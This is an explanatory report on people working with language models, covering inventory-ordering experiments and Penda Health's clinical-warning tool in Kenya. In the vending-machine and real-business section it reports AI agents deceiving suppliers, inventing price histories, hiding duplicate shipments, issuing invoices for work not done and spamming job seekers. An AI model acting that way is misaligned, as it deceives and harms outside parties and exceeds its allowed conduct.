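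In an invented round of the game, a planner sells about 100 pairs of trousers a week, with a standard deviation of 25, and deliveries should take a week. A sale earns $4 and holding a pair for a week costs $1, so the formula's target is 230 pairs. She has 20 pairs on hand and 100 due this week. Another order for 110 pairs, placed a month ago, hasn't arrived.

| | Missing order counted | Missing order written off |
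|---|---|---|
| On hand | 20 | 20 |
| Due this week | 100 | 100 |
| Missing order | 110 | 0 |
| Total | 230 | 120 |
| New order | 0 | 110 |

If she sells 100 pairs this week, she will have 20 left. If she orders no more, she can sell only those 20 next week and will earn $80. If she orders 110, she will sell 100, hold 30 and earn $370, which is $290 more.

She can't be certain that the missing order is lost. If it turns up next week after all, she will have 110 more pairs than she needs, which costs $110 to hold for a week. If $\pi$ is the probability that the order is lost, writing it off pays over these two weeks when

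$$290\,\pi > 110\,(1-\pi), \quad\text{so}\quad \pi > 0.275.$$

After a month without news of a one-week delivery, she could reasonably put the probability well above that. The calculation leaves out later weeks, in which the formula would keep counting the missing 110 pairs. If more shipments disappeared, the missing stock could eventually equal the target, and the formula would stop ordering.

The arithmetic is easy once someone asks whether the stock in transit really exists. An assistant could make that question obvious by listing each outstanding order with its date instead of only the total.

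### Measuring complementarity

Baek and colleagues measure complementarity, the gain over the better of the person and the system alone, as

$$\text{CE} = \bar y_{\text{together}} - \max(\bar y_{\text{person}},\, y_{\text{AI}}),$$

where $\bar y$ is an average score across people. The average was 0.5338 for people who read the model's advice and 0.4842 for the better of the two alternatives. The complementarity effect is therefore

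$$0.5338 - 0.4842 = 0.0496,$$

or about 10% more than the better alternative. The 0.4842 is slightly higher than the model's own average of 0.482, presumably because the researchers chose the better alternative for each product before averaging. The "person alone" in this comparison had the formula's advice, so the effect shows what the language model added to an ordinary planning tool, not to unaided judgement.

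A positive group average doesn't prove that any individual did better than both they and the AI would have done alone. Suppose one person would score 0.30 alone, another 0.60, and the AI 0.45. If the weaker player copies the AI and the stronger one ignores it, they score 0.45 and 0.60. Their average is 0.525, higher than the 0.45 that the AI scores and that the two people would average alone. Yet neither person beat both their own solo score and the AI's.

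Baek and colleagues therefore also calculated the average gain over the better of each person's own score and the model's. It was 0.048 for swimwear, −0.012 for the blazer and 0.022 for trousers, and only the swimwear result was statistically significant. The three average about 0.019. The other 0.030 or so of the complementarity effect is what the group would have gained if each person had only matched the better of the two scores. Matching the better score is still useful, since it requires people to recognise whose plan is better.

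The clearest individual gain was for swimwear, and it didn't come from catching lost orders, because swimwear orders always arrived. Participants' guidance for that product was mostly about falling demand.

Nobody played the same product both with and without the model's advice, so the researchers couldn't directly count how many people benefited. Instead, they calculated a minimum by comparing two groups. The first group played without the advice, and the researchers raised any score below the AI's to the AI's level. The second group played with the advice. Suppose 70% of the first group's adjusted scores were 0.5 or less, but only 30% of the second group's were. The advice must then have lifted at least 40% of people from 0.5 or less to above 0.5. The researchers used the score with the largest gap for each product, which gave minimums of 60.5% for swimwear, 30.2% for the blazer and 35.9%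 for trousers.

These minimums are less secure than they sound because each group had only about 20 people. Two groups of that size with the same underlying ability would typically differ by nearly 20 percentage points at some score by chance. The confidence intervals all exclude zero, but that is weak reassurance because the largest gap can't be negative. The swimwear result is well above what chance would produce, but the blazer result might not be. The method also counts people who gained, however slightly, and doesn't subtract those who did worse.

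The participants were volunteers in a classroom, and the game didn't affect their grades. Experienced planners might catch more of the model's mistakes, or trust their own habits too much. Three products are also a small sample of the ordering problems a company faces, and few real suppliers lose a quarter of their shipments.

### When nobody approves each order

The best-performing mode required a person to read the model's reasoning before every order. At two minutes per order, a company that places 10,000 orders a day would need 333 hours of reading a day, or more than 40 people working full time. Some orders also have to go out within seconds of a price change. Companies therefore have good reason to let language models place at least some orders without approval, and the results then depend on how well the models order on their own.

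Researchers often study ordering decisions with the newsvendor problem, in which a seller chooses one quantity before knowing demand and can't keep the leftovers. The best order is high when the margin is high, because missed sales cost more than leftovers, and low when the margin is low. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) compared language models' average orders with the best order and with human results.

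| | High margin | Low margin |
|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 |
| People | 177 | 134 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |

In this test, people ordered too little at a high margin and too much at a low one. *AIM-Bench* (2025), another test of language models as inventory managers, explains that people tend to start from average or recent demand and don't adjust far enough. GPT-4 hardly adjusted, ordering 182 at a high margin and 175 at a low one. Demand was equally likely to take any value in its range, so the expected loss grew with the square of the distance from the best order. GPT-4's loss was therefore about a fifth smaller than people's at a high margin, but nearly three times as large at a low one.

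These are older models, but Baek and colleagues found a similar weakness in Gemini 3 Flash. As the share of periods that should end with stock left over rose from 50% to 95%, the actual share rose from 47% to 60% under the formula, but only from 74% to 76% when the model ordered alone. A planner might notice that a low-margin product always has too much stock. If nobody checks, the same bias affects every low-margin product, and errors in the same direction don't cancel out.

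### Four language models in the beer game

The beer game is a classroom exercise in which four players run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player orders from the next one up the chain and pays for surplus stock and unfilled orders. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and deliveries usually take two weeks. Small changes in customer demand often grow into large swings in orders at the factory, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect.

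*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) replaced all four players with language models and compared their costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. Without special preparation, Qwen-3 4B, a small model that reasons before answering, had 77% lower costs than the student teams. With better instructions, shared information and a spending limit, its costs were up to 80% lower. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students' without preparation. The costs of GPT-4o mini, an older model, were roughly double the students'.

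Costs varied widely between identical games. Across 30 runs with the same customer demand, Qwen-3 4B's average cost was 1,585, but its worst run cost 2,847. GPT-5 mini averaged 3,927, with a worst run of 8,644. The models' orders also varied more from run to run at each step up the chain, and more in later weeks. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip. It appeared even when customers bought exactly four units every week, so the models must have caused the variation.

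An invented example shows how one odd order spreads. Everyone normally orders 8 units, but one week the retailer's model orders 12 for no good reason. The other three treat any increase as permanent, so each orders the amount its customer requested plus twice the increase to build up stock.

| Player | Normal order | Order after the slip |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 8 | 12 |
| Wholesaler | 8 | 20 |
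| Distributor | 8 | 44 |
| Factory | 8 | 116 |

Four unnecessary units at the shop have become 108 at the factory. If the retailer returns to 8 the next week, the wholesaler sees a fall, applies the same rule in reverse and orders nothing. The extra units still arrive later, so the next decisions start from the wrong amount of stock. Later orders can go wrong without anyone making a new mistake, because each follows the same rule using distorted information.

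Putting a person in each position wouldn't necessarily prevent this. The bullwhip effect is best known from games between people, and on average the students did worse than the newer models. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found language models short-sighted in the beer game, but their decisions were more stable than people's. Players in that study coordinated much better when they shared information. In Long and colleagues' experiments, showing every player the current customer demand lowered costs for all the models. When five weeks of history and an analysis were added, the more advanced models did worse than they had with current demand alone. Someone who could see the whole chain would notice that customers were still buying 8 units, while someone approving only the factory's orders would see a plausible response to a large order.

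Long and colleagues tried asking the models for each order 10 or even 100 times and using the most common answer, but the runs remained just as inconsistent. They conclude that the models lacked a stable ordering rule, so repeated answers reproduced the same mistakes, such as overreacting to unfilled orders or overlooking stock in transit.

Further training worked much better. Long and colleagues trained one shared model on simulated games using experience from all four positions. Its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952 and its worst run from 2,847 to 1,353. When they trained a separate model for each position to minimise only that position's costs, the chain did worse than with the untrained model. Separate companies that each improve their own ordering software could run into the same problem, and none of them can easily collect all the others' cost data.

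### A simulated vending machine business

The beer game requires one decision a week for 25 weeks. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, is longer and less structured. A language model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and the score is the final bank balance.

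In the original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), each task was simple, but performance often deteriorated over long periods. Models misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, then failed to recover. The best recent models no longer decline over the year, according to Andon Labs, and they are good at finding low prices. The Chinese AI news outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Gemini 4 Carbon led in November 2026 with $16,484, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, as cited in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, but this figure does not come from people playing the game.

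A generally stronger model isn't always better at running a shop. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, with $9,628. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40% more than others for the same goods. It also treated the game as a possible test and a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the result. A company with a similar agent might gradually overpay without seeing any alarming orders.

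High profits can also hide bad conduct. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, which made $14,428, kept goods it hadn't paid for. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories when negotiating, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A manager who saw only the bank balance would have rated GPT-6 Sol among the best. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test with several vending sites, similarly argues that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails.

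Judging by final results can even reward doing nothing. On 30 November 2026, three leading models each started five real businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000 and no human help, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89, although its businesses sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2's businesses made 11 sales but lost about $203 on average. The businesses ran for only 77 hours, so these losses don't show how the agents would do over a year.

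### Caps, exceptions and reversible orders

A company can limit what the software may do, as a middle course between approving every order and approving none. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, suggest capping the size of orders, blocking new orders when stock is already above a threshold, and starting with small trials whose results are compared with those of people. Ordinary software can enforce such limits, so they hold even when the model's reasoning goes wrong.

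In Long and colleagues' tests with the beer game, a spending limit cut Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22% and the cost of its worst run by 45%. The typical variation between runs fell from 26% of the average cost to 12%. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that a spending limit reduced this model's cost by only 3%, so the benefit may depend heavily on the exact limit or on how they tested it.

Choosing the limit is difficult because it requires estimating future demand. Long and colleagues set it at twice total customer demand. In the standard version of their game, customers buy 4 units a week for four weeks and then 8 a week, for a total of 184 over 25 weeks, so the limit would be 368. A company doesn't know that total in advance. If it expected 100 units and demand turned out to be 300, a limit of 200 would prevent the software from meeting real orders. If it expected 500, a limit of 1,000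 would restrict the software very little.

A cap on large orders also can't catch an order that the software should have placed but didn't, as in the trousers example. The company would need another rule, such as alerting a planner when a delivery is a week overdue or when the software orders nothing although stock is running out.

Rules like these send only unusual cases to a person. *The Rise of Supply Chains That Adapt*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, describes the same change in planners' work, from routine execution to supervising and handling exceptions. Whether this arrangement works depends on how well the rules pick out the bad orders. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 daily orders are wrong, and its rules flag 80 of those along with 2% of the good ones.

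| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders | 80 | 20 |
| Good orders | 198 | 9,702 |

Planners now have 278 orders to check, which takes about nine hours instead of 333 hours. But 71% of the flagged orders are fine, so a planner may get used to approving them. Also, 20 wrong orders a day still go out unchecked. Checking a small random sample of unflagged orders would show the company roughly how many wrong orders its rules miss.

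Sending whole product categories to a person can backfire, as full human involvement did for new products at the consumer-goods company in China. An overdue delivery is a better reason to involve a planner, because she can ask the supplier about it.

A company can also decide which orders need approval by whether it can undo them. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven AI agents $300 and a computer, and told it to make as much money as possible. One agent sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it hadn't done, though Bottleneck Labs could void them. Another collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them unwanted messages, which nobody could unsend.

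For a purchase order, the comparison can be put in numbers. Let $e$ be the chance that an order is wrong, $r$ the share of wrong orders that a reviewer would catch, $\ell$ the loss that the company couldn't recover by correcting the order later, and $c$ the cost of a review. Approval before the order goes out is worthwhile when

$$r\,e\,\ell > c.$$

Suppose the software gets 1% of orders wrong for both standard goods and custom-made parts, a reviewer catches half of those errors, and each review costs $2. For standard goods that the company can return for $20, a review before ordering saves an average of 10 cents, less than the review costs, so it makes sense to send the order and check it later. For custom-made parts with a non-refundable $5,000 payment, a review saves an average of $25, so a planner should approve the order first.

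The loss also grows with time. If a supplier accepts free cancellations until 6 p.m., a planner can review the day's orders together at 5 p.m. By the next morning, the supplier may have ordered its own materials, and cancelling would cost more and send a false demand signal up the supply chain.

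## A language model that checks clinicians' decisions in Kenya

At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, a language model checks clinicians' work. This reverses the arrangement in which a planner reviews and approves a model's orders. Penda's clinical officers train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. They treat patients of all ages, often without a specialist to consult.

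Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, describes one such check in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow box appeared on her screen with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

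### What AI Consult reads and when it interrupts

The yellow box came from AI Consult, a tool inside Penda's medical record software. It comments without being asked, so it is a check rather than a conversation. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medication, the software sends GPT-4o everything she has recorded about the visit so far. The prompt also includes a summary of clinical guidelines, background on Penda's clinics, and examples of each kind of warning. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

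| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | Nothing, though she can open the comment |
| Red | Safety-critical concerns | Read and acknowledge the comment before continuing |

Even after a red warning, she can leave her decision as it was.

An earlier version of the tool commented only when a clinician pressed a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then made the checks automatic, and first tried running them when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient, and it was awkward to change them.

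The other difficulty was alert fatigue, in which people start to ignore warnings because too many of them are unhelpful. In early tests, red warnings appeared whenever a patient's history was incomplete. The missing details were reasonable to ask about, but collecting them all would have required too big a change in how Penda's clinicians worked, so the developers relaxed that rule. They kept the red warning for missing vital signs, such as temperature, because a clinician needs these to choose tests and make a diagnosis. They also added the green tick because, without it, clinicians had waited in case a warning was coming.

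### Fewer errors once clinicians acted on the warnings

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had it, rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

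These are relative reductions. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Together, the figures imply that, by the panel's standard, clinicians made diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

Penda had to do more than install the software to get these results. It tracked the share of visits that were "left in red", meaning that the last check in at least one category still gave a red warning. The software ran the same checks for clinicians without the tool but didn't show them the results. At first the share was 35–40% in both groups, so the warnings were changing little. Penda made the software faster and more reliable, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote it, coached clinicians individually, and showed each clinician how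 their rate compared with their peers'. The share then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. In the first month, before most of this effort, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were only 6% and 4%, too small to distinguish from chance.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the panel judged written records. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 for those without it. A physician who reads a fuller note may rate the decision as better even if the patient got the same treatment. Physicians on the panel also agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors.

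OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, helped analyse and report it, and selected the physicians on the panel. All but one of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much these ties could have biased the results, but an independent trial would be more convincing.

The colours were only a rough guide to quality. The panel found a treatment error in 68% of visits whose final treatment check was red, 54% of those with yellow and 34% of those with green, so a clinician who took the green tick as approval would have been wrong about a third of the time. For decisions about which tests to order, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour.

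### A trial that followed patients for two weeks

A more independent test began in April 2025, a few days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design, analysis or publication.

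Researchers telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. They counted treatment as having failed if, for example, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency care, had received an inappropriate prescription or had died. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the reported events without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not.

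After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. NPR reports this as a 23% decrease in failures, although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjusted and unadjusted results can differ in direction because patients with and without the tool were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another contributed 90 with it and 585 without.

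An invented example shows how this works. At a clinic with many serious cases, treatment fails for 4% of patients without the tool and 3% with it. At another clinic, it fails for 1.2% without the tool and 1% with it, so the tool helps at both. But suppose the first clinic treats 3,000 of the 4,000 patients whose clinicians use the tool, and only 1,000 of the 4,000 whose clinicians don't. The overall failure rate is then 1.9% without the tool and 2.5% with it.

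The same physicians also rated 2,000 visit records. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. These ratings have the same weakness as those in the first study, and clinicians could also copy the model's suggestions into their notes. Most of the more concrete measures showed no difference. Clinicians with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly or to diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition, though some of these comparisons involved few patients. They spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, while the model cost 4 cents.

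The physicians also examined 1,000 red warnings. They considered the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 521 of these were among the 805 cases in which the clinician did not fully follow the advice. Clinicians therefore often relied on the advice too little, whereas in the loan experiment the main problem was giving in to bad advice.

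Some of this resistance may have been reasonable. In the first study, one clinician complained of getting red warnings about injections even after the clinician had noted that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Penda could investigate further by calculating RAIR and RSR, which neither study reports. Its software records the data needed for both ratios, including the clinician's first decision, the model's comment and the final decision.

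### Why better decisions may not show in the failure rate

Researchers call a trial's chance of detecting a real effect its statistical power. Agweyu and colleagues planned for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. To detect a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with that power, each group needs roughly

$$n = 1.5 \times (1.96+0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

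patients. The factor of 1.5 is the trial's allowance for similarities between patients of the same clinician. Because the difference in the denominator is squared, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of patients.

| Failure rate without the tool | Failure rate with the tool | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 7,000 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 32,000 |
| 2% | 1.74% | 128,000 |
| 2% | 1.86% | 450,000 |

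The third row assumes that failures fall by 13%, as treatment errors did in the first study. Even that may be optimistic, because most errors in primary care don't lead to a treatment failure. The tool prevented about 7 treatment errors per 100 visits in that study. If one in 50 of those errors would have led to a failure, the failure rate would drop by only 0.14 percentage points, as in the last row. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) that many patients in primary care have conditions that clear up without much treatment. A child with a cold, for example, will usually recover with or without an unnecessary antibiotic.

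The trial therefore can't show whether AI Consult helps patients. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, but their confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, so a large relative reduction in those odds is still possible.

The trial's design may also have reduced the measured benefit. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, although coaching had made a clear difference in the first study. Clinicians in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could exchange ideas. Some clinicians without the tool may have used it a few weeks earlier and kept what they had learned.

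### Physician first or model first

AI Consult always comments after the clinician has made a decision. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether that order matters. They gave 70 physicians in the United States an hour to work on up to six written cases based on real patients. Some physicians saw GPT-4's assessment before giving their own. The others answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical databases, and could revise their answers after seeing the model's assessment. In both groups, the model could also compare the two assessments, and physicians could discuss the case with it.

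| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physician first, then model | 82% |
| Model first, then physician | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Physicians did better with the model in either order than with ordinary resources, and the difference between the two orders was not significant. The trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. But physicians who saw the model's answer first did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment.

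The 75% in the first row comes from the initial answers of the physicians who answered first. They then reviewed each case again with the model's advice, so part of their improvement could have come from reconsidering the case. Their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Physicians didn't need a conversation to change their minds. Fourteen of the 43 who answered first wrote nothing to the model beyond the required text, and all 14 revised an answer after reading its assessment.

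Having the physician answer first also affected the model. Everett and colleagues found that all three of a physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list in 3% of sampled cases when the model went first, but in 48% when the physician did, despite instructions to disregard the physician's answer. A physician who reads such a list may take agreement as confirmation when the model has partly repeated her own view. AI Consult might have the same problem, since it reads the clinician's diagnosis before judging it. Software could avoid this by getting the model's assessment before adding the physician's answer to the prompt, and showing her that assessment only after she has committed to her own.

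No group did better than the model alone, so the physicians added nothing measurable on these cases. *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning* (2024), an earlier trial with the same cases, found that physicians with ordinary access to a language model did no better than those without it, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement since then to their custom instructions, but their participants also had more experience with such models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of clinical studies, found that clinicians working with a model didn't consistently do better than the model alone.

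In Everett and colleagues' trial, the model was more accurate than the physicians, so being swayed by it usually helped them. Seeing the model's answer first could be a disadvantage when it is wrong.

### Physicians who received deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in Pakistan that tested how errors in a language model's advice affect physicians' diagnoses. The 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

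Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The gap was larger, at 18 points, for how often their first-choice diagnosis was correct.

The averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the cases with flawed advice was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians consulted GPT-4o. If the errors affected only those physicians, their loss on the cases with flawed advice was about 40 points.

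The trial had no group without AI, so part of the 14 points is the benefit physicians missed by not getting good advice, and the rest, if any, is the harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a study that compared the accuracy of 223 health professionals with and without AI recommendations. Incorrect recommendations made them significantly less accurate than having none.

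Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The radiologists saw the suggestion with each image, whereas Penda's clinicians record their own decision first. They therefore have a judgement to defend, but no study has tested how well they stick to it when AI Consult is deliberately made to give wrong advice.

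### Feedback, time pressure and false alarms in planning

A company can measure its planners' results more easily than Penda can measure patient outcomes, because it learns how much of every product it sold, while only about one patient in 50 has a treatment failure. The company could copy Penda's silent checks by recording warnings for all products but showing planners only a random half of the warnings. It could then compare forecast errors between the two halves to see whether the warnings helped.

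Sales figures don't show how many more customers wanted a product that sold out. Feedback from patients can be misleading. In the first Penda study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients may have been more satisfied when they got the medicine they expected. A clinician who judged her prescriptions by whether patients went elsewhere would wrongly conclude that the inappropriate ones were better.

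The warnings also gave clinicians feedback. During the first study, the share of visits in which a clinician's first entries triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but hardly changed among those without it. Clinicians with the tool had probably learned to avoid some mistakes, though they may also have learned what to write to avoid a warning. A planner might find that typing "promotion" next to a large order stops the software from flagging it.

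Clinicians have much less time than most planners. Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour. Penda chose GPT-4o over slower models that reason for longer, because advice that arrives after the decision is of little use. A planner who reviews orders in the afternoon can usually wait a few minutes for a stronger model and then check its claim against company records. Timing still matters for her, since a warning about an order is most useful before she has promised a customer a delivery date.

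False alarms take time to read, and a planner who follows one may replace a good order with a bad one. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in medicine, cites a study in which erroneous warnings from prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall. False alarms also cause alert fatigue, as in this invented example.

| Setting | Warnings a day | Warnings that are right | Share the planner reads carefully | Errors corrected |
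|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 15 | 80% | 12 |
| Sensitive | 60 | 25 | 40% | 10 |

The sensitive setting detects ten more errors, but the planner corrects two fewer because she has started to skim. A company that counted only the errors its software detected would choose the wrong setting.

The right setting also depends on how much harm a missed error would do. A clinic checking infants for heart defects should accept many false alarms to catch one real case. A planner shouldn't have to check as many for a box of screws, but might for a sensor the factory can't run without.

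## Interface changes tested against over-trust

The timing of warnings mattered at Penda. Researchers have also tested other interface changes, including links to sources, counter-arguments, forced pauses and clarifying questions. Most of these changes take up the user's time, and none of the tests described here involved working planners.

### Sources and visible contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictitious assistant called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Some answers came alone, while others came with an explanation, three links to sources, or both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

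| Shown with the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources shown without an explanation made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. When answers came with neither, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong unaided.

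The best display depends on how often the assistant is right. Adding an explanation to the sources raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. If $p$ is the share of answers that are right, the explanation helps overall when

$$6.5\,p > 8.7\,(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p > 0.57.$$

A useful planning assistant should be right more often than that, so a company would usually do better to show both. But the explanation would still make planners less likely to catch the wrong answers.

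Sources also have to be easy to open. Participants clicked on a link in only 26% of the cases that had links, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. They also spent about twice as long on each question, at two minutes. They may already have been more careful people. Most of them still gave the wrong answer, although the sources were real and generally accurate.

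People looked at far more of the evidence in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, where documents opened next to the claim instead of on another website. Almost all participants opened at least one document for every claim, and about two-thirds opened all of them. The studies differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a planning tool should show the relevant sales record beside the forecast.

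Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues found these contradictions in the model's text and didn't assign them at random, so the questions may explain some of the difference. They suggest that software could highlight contradictions. A planning tool could find some by checking, for example, that regional forecasts add up to the national total.

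### Counter-arguments when trust is high

A planner who rejects all of an assistant's advice needs different help from one who accepts all of it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested an assistant that changes what it shows according to how much the user trusts it. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

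Doctors' trust in the AI strongly predicted whether they accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The adaptive assistant added an argument for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. The table shows results for lay people who answered science questions with help from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. It covers only cases where the person and the model initially disagreed.

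| | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final answers when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Each question had two options, so these rates convert directly into the ratios used elsewhere. RAIR rose from 0.35 to 0.56 when trust was low, and RSR rose from 0.44 to 0.58 when trust was high. Each group had only 30 people. In related experiments with a simulated AI, the same approach improved doctors' diagnoses.

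In those experiments, doctors' accuracy fell when they saw a supporting argument with every recommendation. Counter-arguments helped less when they appeared every time, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely.

The way Llama produced its counter-arguments may have contributed to the result. Llama answered each question ten times, and the software recommended the most common answer. A counter-argument appeared only if at least one attempt reached the other answer. Users were therefore more likely to see one when Llama was uncertain and its recommendation was more likely to be wrong.

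This design is hard to transfer to planning because it depends on an estimate of how much the planner trusts the assistant. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from earlier decisions and outcomes, but their methods detected low and high trust poorly. A planner could rate her trust once a week, but she wouldn't learn immediately whether each forecast was right, as the participants did, so her ratings would be less informed. High trust also isn't a fault if the assistant is much more accurate than she is.

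### Pauses and prompts that make people think

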